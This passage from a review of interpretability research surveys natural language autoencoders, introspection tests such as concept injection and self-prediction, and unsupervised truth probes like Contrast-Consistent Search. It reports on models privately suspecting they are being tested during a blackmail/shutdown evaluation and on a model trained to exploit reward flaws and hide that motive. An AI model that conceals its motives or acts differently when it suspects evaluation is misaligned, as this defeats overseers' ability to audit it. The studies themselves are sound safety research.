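| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing defects, and a judge could classify the source texts from them about as accurately. Predictions of whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification improved by 2.4 points for Gemma but worsened by 2.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Apertus.

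Most claims were still unsupported, and the blind spot does not fully explain why. It explains why informative text can go unrewarded, but not why false text is rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between their runs make it hard to attribute the results to the new objective alone.

### Reports of unspoken suspicion

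Claims about what a model is thinking are the ones Anthropic most wants from NLAs, but they are harder to check than claims about a text, which can be compared with the text itself. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use for blackmail. In a transcript where Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

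To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if at least one description did. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the rate at 26% on a popular set of coding problems and 16% on a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

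Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on each of the 11 evaluations they tried. The measure rose when they added a direction associated with being tested to Claude's activations, and fell when they subtracted that direction.

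The measure can also miss Claude's awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which Claude openly voiced suspicion, and even descriptions from positions next to those remarks did not mention the suspicion. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not as the probability that Claude believes it is being tested.

In one auditing experiment, researchers knew the correct answer because they had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this motive. According to Anthropic, an automated auditor with no access to the training data uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one. This shows that the descriptions can be useful, but some clues may have come from the verbalizer itself rather than the activations, because the verbalizer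 began as a copy of the altered model and inherited what that model had learned.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property for these purposes. A description can give enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They compare this to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to find the suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

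A description of a model's internal state might have two parts. One lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and the other interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The trigger words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state. If someone replaced the interpretation with a false claim, such as that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

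On this view, the claim-deletion test measured how closely claims relate to the text, not whether they are true. False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, and true claims helped most because they tend to be the most closely related. The data fit both this reading and the weaker claim that truth itself helps somewhat. More importantly, the test covered only claims about the source text, so it provides no evidence on claims about the model's reasoning.

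Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to the evidence on test awareness. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The experiments that added a direction to the activations partly answer this objection, because they left the prompt's format unchanged. They show that the verbalizer can recognise a representation of testing, but they don't show that the representation works as a belief.

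Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying and describing directly. A language model read either an NLA description or the original conversation and then had to pick the true summary from a line-up. In one kind of line-up, the false options were summaries of other conversations. In the other, they were copies of the true summary with one or two claims changed. Some line-ups give away the answer by their wording, so the score subtracts the result obtained with a description of an unrelated conversation:

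gain = (score − score with unrelated evidence) / (1 − score with unrelated evidence)

Readers of the Qwen NLA's descriptions were good at finding the right conversation, with gains of 58% or more. In the test with altered summaries, the language model's gain was 12% with Qwen's descriptions and about 25% with Gemma's, compared with at least 92% when it was given the conversation itself.

Denamganaï also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal how a model reached its answer. The prompt included a hint to a multiple-choice question, and a second run without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this causal role from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. The result is what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, although the models were small and the larger Claude NLAs might do better.

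### Editing the description to change behaviour

The best reply to this argument comes from experiments in which editing a description changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then took these steps:

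1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ.
3. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the end of the line, h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.

At high enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer.

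Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely even if the model had no plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description and adding the resulting direction made odd answers much more common, more so than adding a random direction did. The edit introduced no number that the model could copy. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

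Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affected the model, but deny that this supports the reconstruction score. The word "mouse" led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and the model's later output showed what that region does. A word that identified the same region but described it wrongly would have earned the same score. The reward experiment shows that the state influenced the choice of number, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output.

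This answer is convincing about the score, but the experiments are still evidence for the descriptions they tested. The description of the couplet led to a prediction about the model's behaviour, and the prediction could have failed.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the words reflect what activations contain. The researchers added and subtracted activations in the pattern "king − man + woman" and gave the results to the released verbalizers for four open models. The descriptions contained the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never the subtracted word. The researchers also subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these models.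 In Šekrst and Geld's terms, this is successful identification, which is enough for finding a concealed word.

Šekrst and Geld propose using the editing method as a routine check on claims about what a state does. An auditor would change the claim and see whether the reconstruction moved. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score would not support the claim. If it moved, the auditor would add the resulting direction to the model's activations and see whether the model behaved as the claim predicts. A failure at this step would be ambiguous, because the couplet experiment failed about half the time even though the model seems to have planned its rhyme.

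## Does a failed round trip show that a model lacks introspection?

An NLA's verbalizer receives the activation it has to describe, but in an ordinary round trip the model receives only text. If the model cannot recover the original, an observer may conclude that it has no access to its own workings, reasoning that if it knew how it had produced the text, it should be able to work backwards.

A failed round trip is almost no evidence about whether a model can introspect. The activations that produced the text existed only during the forward step. The backward step runs in a fresh context, where the model computes new activations as it reads. A model with perfect access to these new activations could describe exactly how it was reading the text and still be unable to recover the original. Recovery takes skill at the inverse task, such as factoring a number or decompressing a file. A model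 that can introspect would therefore fail about as often as an equally skilled model that cannot, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The two steps share only the weights, which could help a model that knows its own habits. Suppose a model describes 70 as "likely" and 80 as "probable", while most other models do the reverse. If it knows this about itself, it can decode its own phrases better than a reader who relies on ordinary usage. But it might decode them equally well without this knowledge, because it uses the same learned associations between words and numbers in both steps.

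### When more than one answer is right

A mismatch is better evidence of poor self-knowledge when a task has several correct answers and two separate replies have to agree. Skill at the task does not determine which correct answer to give, so a model may need to know which one it tends to choose to make its replies match.

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with number sequences on the OpenAI models of the time. The sequence 7, 11, 15 fits the rule 4x + 3, which gives 19 next. It also fits a rule that combines the binary digits of 3x with those of 3, which gives 15 next. A model gave the next number in one context and, in another, wrote the rule as a line of code, choosing from the kinds of rule listed in the prompt. The two replies were consistent if the rule produced both the sequence and the next number the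 model had given.

| Model | Consistent replies | Expected if the model chose at random among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The models agreed with themselves far more often than they would by chance, but they did not need self-knowledge to do so. Most people would also continue 7, 11, 15 with 19 and give 4x + 3 as the rule, because that rule is simpler. A model that prefers simple rules both when continuing a sequence and when stating its rule will match itself without representing anything about itself, and will also match any other model with the same preference. In line with this explanation, the share of consistent replies hardly changed when the researchers told the models to choose randomly among the possible rules.

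Mismatches are also hard to interpret, because writing the rule was harder than continuing the sequence. When only one continuation was possible, GPT-4 gave the right next number 79% of the time but the exact rule only 59% of the time, so some of its inconsistent replies probably just came from getting the rule wrong.

Bartsch and colleagues also asked the models whether their rules and continuations agreed. The two older models answered yes too often and GPT-4 answered no too often, which the researchers attribute to the models' poor calibration about their own consistency. The prompt asked whether a given rule fitted a given sequence, without mentioning who had written them. A model could answer by doing the arithmetic, so its errors are weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

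### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

A tester can separate self-knowledge from general knowledge by having an outsider make the same predictions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes experiments that made this comparison with people. Outside observers guessed what had influenced the participants about as well as the participants could say. People seemed to be applying common theories about what influences a choice, rather than observing how they had made theirs. In another study the paper describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Some researchers go further and regard human introspection as an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

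Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built a version of this comparison for language models:

1. They recorded how a model, M1, answered many ordinary prompts, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji".
2. They trained M1 to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second letter, without writing the answer first.
3. They trained a different model, M2, on the same facts about M1.
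4. They tested both models' predictions of M1's answers to new kinds of prompt.

If M1 relied only on patterns in the training examples, M2 should have predicted M1's behaviour about as well. But Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage also held in the other direction, with GPT-4o scoring 49.4% on itself and Llama scoring 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

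In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do, but the model still partly updated its predictions. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

The ability was narrow. Before the training, the models did little or no better than always naming the most common answer. Even after it, they could not predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

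Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by internally computing the answer it would give, then working out the requested property, such as the answer's second letter. This would explain the failures on long answers, which a model cannot compute in a single internal pass. It would also explain why success at self-prediction need not help with a round trip. In self-prediction, the model sees the original prompt and can simulate its response, but in the backward step it doesn't have the original, so it would have to simulate the forward step on one candidate after another until one produced the right text.

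### A comparison with near-twins

The advantage over outsiders could also arise because M1 and M2 differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the two models were. A model is always most similar to itself, so its statements may fit its own behaviour best even if they come from general knowledge.

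They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, in a way that allows for this. Each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply to the other. If models can introspect, model A's stated preferences should fit A's own probabilities better than they fit model B's, even when B is almost identical to A. Some of the model pairs were very similar, such as two copies of a model trained from different random starting weights.

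The researchers found no such advantage. The models judged grammar well both when asked and when their preferences were measured from their probabilities, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result, even with strings of random words that had no right answer.

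However, a real advantage is hard to detect when the models are near-twins. Suppose a model's statements correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.95 with its twin's. The statements would then be expected to correlate at about 0.24 with the twin's probabilities. The grammar analysis used 294 sentence pairs, too few to reliably detect such a small difference in any one pair of models. Comparisons with less similar models avoid this problem, and in those comparisons the models' statements fit their own probabilities slightly less well than similarity alone would predict.

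Both studies can be right. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior. Song and colleagues tested models without that training, and they accept that larger, closed models might do better.

Song, Lederman and colleagues make a related proposal in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, which counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. GPT-5's round trip through word problems does not meet this standard, because an outside reader did at least as well.

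### Two conditions for introspection

Beating an outsider may still not be enough. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

- *Privileged access*: the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- *Second-order computation*: the report comes from a representation of the model's own state, such as "my answer was a guess", and not just from the state itself.

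The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that classifies a review as negative uses its activations to do so, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Even a report about activations may not involve self-monitoring. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The report would often be right, but the rule would not represent the activations as its own state. Self-simulation meets the first condition but not necessarily the second, since the model may compute its answer in the ordinary way and then process it further.

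Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In the first, researchers derive labels from a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences describing good and bad behaviour and took correct labels as evidence that the model could monitor its activations.

A model may be able to guess the labels from the sentences alone. When a probe trained to detect unethical behaviour supplied the labels, Llama-3.1-8B could judge the ethics of each sentence. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary pattern in the activations, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. Other labels came from the main direction in which the activations varied. For these, a simple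 classifier given only the word embeddings, before the model had processed them, did as well as the model or better.

They found a similar problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). A prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France, and the model had to classify the internal strength of each competing belief into one of three levels. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time about the learned belief and 42% about the contradicting one. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" scored 57% and 50%. The classifier may have had an advantage, since it could learn from up to 450 examples while the model saw 30, but its success shows that the labels could be predicted without access to the model's internal states.

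These controls remove the evidence for introspection but do not show that it is absent. A model might have access to meaningful states and still be unable to report an arbitrary pattern in its activations. Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) better controlled. Models learned to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then reported those weights accurately. Nobody could have guessed the weights from the questions. The models may still have been recalling stored information about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

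A plain round trip meets neither condition. The decoder works from the transformed text, which any other reader can see, and it has to represent the original text, not its own state. Even if a model decodes its own text better than every outsider, it may do so by following a private convention that it doesn't represent.

A tester could test self-knowledge more directly by asking the model, before each round trip, to predict whether it will recover the original. A second model, trained on the first model's past results, would also predict whether the first will succeed. Unlike a pass rate alone, more accurate predictions from the first model would be some evidence of privileged access.

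### Planting a concept in the activations

The other kind of experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed. The method, concept injection, has three steps:

1. Record the model's activations on a text in capital letters and on a control text, and subtract one from the other. The difference represents the concept of capitals.
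2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, add the difference to the model's activations while it answers.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. When concepts were injected at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named them about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought.

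There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. That makes the models at least six or seven times as likely to report an injection when there was one as when there wasn't. A denial is only weak evidence that there was no injection, because the models also failed to identify the concept in about 80% of injection trials. A failed introspective report is weak evidence by itself, and so is a failed round trip.

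Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to depend on it internally, without the model reading its own output. The fourth requirement is that the model represent its state as a state, which is close to Singh and colleagues' second condition. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement, and warns that they may invent other details about an injection, such as that it felt "overly intense".

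In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked about it in the next turn. Claude called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude based its answer on its earlier activations, which are available within a single conversation but not in a round trip with a fresh context.

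People can also accept a choice that was not theirs, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps and fluently explained their supposed choice, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of introspection in people too, and missing a swap does not show that a person has no introspection at all.

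### A year of disputed replications

Injection detection might reflect a general sense that something is unusual, rather than detection of the injection itself. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an injection was also unusual, so the two explanations predict the same answers. Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and added an instruction to the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X."

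Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But when their only options were "injection" and "nothing", they often called the instruction an injection too. This result alone is not very damaging, because "injection" was the nearest available description of an odd instruction. The stronger evidence is that when the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation of either kind. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed with three options.

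Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may track irregularity in general. They do not claim that the models cannot introspect, and they acknowledge that telling the two manipulations apart would not prove that they can. A model could monitor its own state accurately without knowing what caused it.

*Introspection or entropy?* (2026) suggests that an injection may simply distort the output and make "yes" more likely whatever the question. The post compares the introspection question with unrelated factual questions and concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection.

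Models also appear to detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model's replies denied any injection, but the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its final output, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection might work, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

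The signal also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The new prompt raised this information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the about 3.2 bits needed for perfect identification. A general sense of irregularity cannot explain why the signal differed between concepts, since it would be the same for every concept. But the information could come directly from the injected concept, without the model representing that concept as part of its own state.

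*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and reruns existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also examines whether models deny injections because of how they describe themselves as AIs, and how much of the evidence other explanations could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors generally undermine the case for introspection, though a definitive answer isn't yet possible.

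The question is hard to settle partly because Lindsey's strongest results came from Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot alter, while the critics' experiments used open models. Shiller argues that researchers with access to the closed models must now show that those models are different. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports are often not enough to show introspection, and that researchers need evidence of a shared internal process behind the state and the report.

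### Confidence that follows consistency

Models can also learn to report something about themselves other than what the tester intended. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would choose the right option. They compared each prediction with the model's real accuracy and with the consistency of its answers:

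consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model finds every option equally likely and 1 if it always chooses the same one. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a probe on their activations reached 0.73, on topics left out of the training. The improvement hid a difference between subjects:

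| Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The arithmetic test questions were more similar to the training questions than the medical ones were. Across the models, confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar questions it tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. On many medical questions, Qwen consistently chose the same wrong option and was far too confident. Its predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its real accuracy was often close to zero.

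In such cases, the model has learned something about itself. Its confidence correctly reflects how settled its answer is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. So training may not help a model recognise errors it makes consistently, which repeated sampling also misses. Yax and colleagues' main comparison does not show whether the models used privileged access, because another model might learn to predict which questions produce settled answers.

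Newer models can lack even basic self-knowledge. In quick tests from December 2026, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that leading models could identify their model family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own general ability. Giving models web access and letting them test themselves by writing code barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a model released after that date, which an outsider could also have done.

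## Can consistency alone pick out what a model believes?

Models' reports about themselves are often unreliable, so some researchers have tried to read beliefs directly from activations. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to separate true statements from false ones if people label enough examples. But the labels reflect what people think is true, which may differ from what the model believes, and people cannot provide labels for questions they cannot answer.

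If a model believes that cats are mammals, it should also reject the claim that they are not. Researchers might be able to find a model's beliefs without labelled answers by searching inside it for something that is consistent in this way.

### A search without answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy such logical constraints. The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions:

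1. Write each question with both answers, which gives a statement x+ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and its opposite x− ("Are cats mammals? No").
2. Run the model on both statements and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes only from the final word.
4. Train a probe to turn each activation φ into a number between 0 and 1, p = σ(θ·φ + b), which should represent the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts θ and b, and σ squeezes the result into the right range.
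5. Answer "Yes" if the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above 0.5.

Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of this loss:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The squared difference is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. It would also be zero for a probe that answered 0.5 to everything. The confidence term, on the right, is zero only when the probe gives one of the statements a probability of 0, so it would add a loss of 0.25 for that probe. The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, since it would be zero for a probe that called every statement false.

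The loss cannot show which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that swaps truth and falsehood everywhere can score equally well. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the better of the two readings. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could be used to make this choice without labels.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labelled answers. A CCS probe trained on one kind of task often worked on another, which suggests that it had not just learned a quirk of one set of questions.

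In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it answered directly, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual prompt may have confused the model, since the researchers found that correctly answered questions affected it in much the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that the model still believed the truth while giving false answers. The researchers did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

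### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe that gives h to x+ and 1 − h to x−. The loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

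The consistency term is zero because 1 − (1 − h) equals h. The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss.

Suppose the feature is that the question mentions a banana:

| Question | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a banana a fruit? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is a banana a metal? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
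| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

The probe outputs "Yes" for every question about bananas and "No" for all others, yet its loss is as low as that of a probe that is always right.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second result for probes of any quality. They used a corrected confidence term, because the original one favoured low outputs:

min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}²

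Suppose a probe outputs 0.8 for x+ and 0.3 for x−. Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.7, which reverses the probe's answer. The consistency term is still 0.01, and the corrected confidence term is still 0.04. Reversing the answers to any set of questions therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe can be made to follow any pattern of answers with the same loss.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of features already present in the activations. A probe that only detected bananas would give x+ and x− the same score and have a high loss. To get a low loss, it needs a feature that combines the banana with the final word and so takes opposite values for "banana, Yes" and "banana, No". Only experiments can show whether a model represents such combinations and whether they stand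 out more than truth does.

### What the search found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to prompts and checked what CCS learned. They also tested two methods that don't use logic: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and sorting the activations into two clusters.

In one experiment, researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using contrast pairs in which the same review was labelled positive in one version and negative in the other. They ended half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed", at random. Without these words, all three methods identified the sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and clustering separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which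 differed only in their random starting values, and some of these probes separated the prompts perfectly.

Because real data rarely contains anything so artificial, the researchers next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion unusually relevant. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

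In a subtler version, the prompt showed that Alice refused to classify any text as being about a company because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on texts about companies but answered correctly on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers here.

In the film-review experiments, a probe trained on labelled answers still worked well, so the activations contained the right answer, but the unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature. Logical consistency also seems to have contributed little to CCS's original success, since PCA reached 70.1% in Burns and colleagues' tests, about one percentage point less than CCS.

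### Would more logic help?

CCS uses only one rule, that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. A stricter search could require many claims to be consistent with each other, which would probably rule out irrelevant features such as whether the word "banana" appears in the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that consistency alone would be enough. Representing what different people believe, including political groups and followers of superstitions, helps a model predict what people write. Those beliefs can be as logically consistent as the model's own, so adding consistency rules would not separate them. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

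Their experiments do not prove that the probes found Alice's beliefs. As they acknowledge, a probe could have got the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion.

The search also depends on the model representing truth consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on labelled statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, then tested them on negated versions of the statements. With Llama-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. With Llama-3.1-8B, they beat chance on four topics, and with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all six. Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models, not the probes. A search like CCS may therefore work better on larger models, but these models are probably also better at representing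 other people's beliefs.

Another repair tries to weaken the distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after step 3 removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". It proposes sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and carrying out step 3 separately within each one. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate clusters, this should make the difference between them less prominent.

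### Three harder tests

By 2026, researchers had several ways to draw accurate answers from a model without labels, a goal they call unsupervised elicitation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. In those tests, truth is often the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these advantages:

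| Challenge | Data | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands out more than truth | Pairs of solutions to maths problems | A professor agrees with one solution, chosen at random, or one has odd punctuation or a different tense |
| | Political statements | Political leaning competes with accuracy |
| | Comments on news sites | One trait, such as toxicity, competes with another, such as sexual explicitness |
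| Unbalanced training data | Solutions to maths problems | Between 0% and 100% are correct |
| | Sequences of computer commands | 50%, 99% or 100% are safe |
| Questions with no definite answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Only the maths can be right or wrong |

They ran CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies it to harder questions.

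The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, whereas changing the tense usually changed it by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably reduce the opinion's effect on CCS or PCA. When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were accurate.

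On unbalanced data, CCS and PCA did much worse when every maths solution in the training data was correct, but did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong. The second result is surprising because, if every solution is wrong, all the statements that call a solution correct are false and all those that call one incorrect are true. Subtracting each group's average should then also remove the difference between true and false.

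On the computer commands, when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance). It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

For questions with no definite answer, Canavan and colleagues wanted extreme scores for the maths solutions and scores near the middle for the political opinions. They measured this as

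relative confidence = ½ · Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

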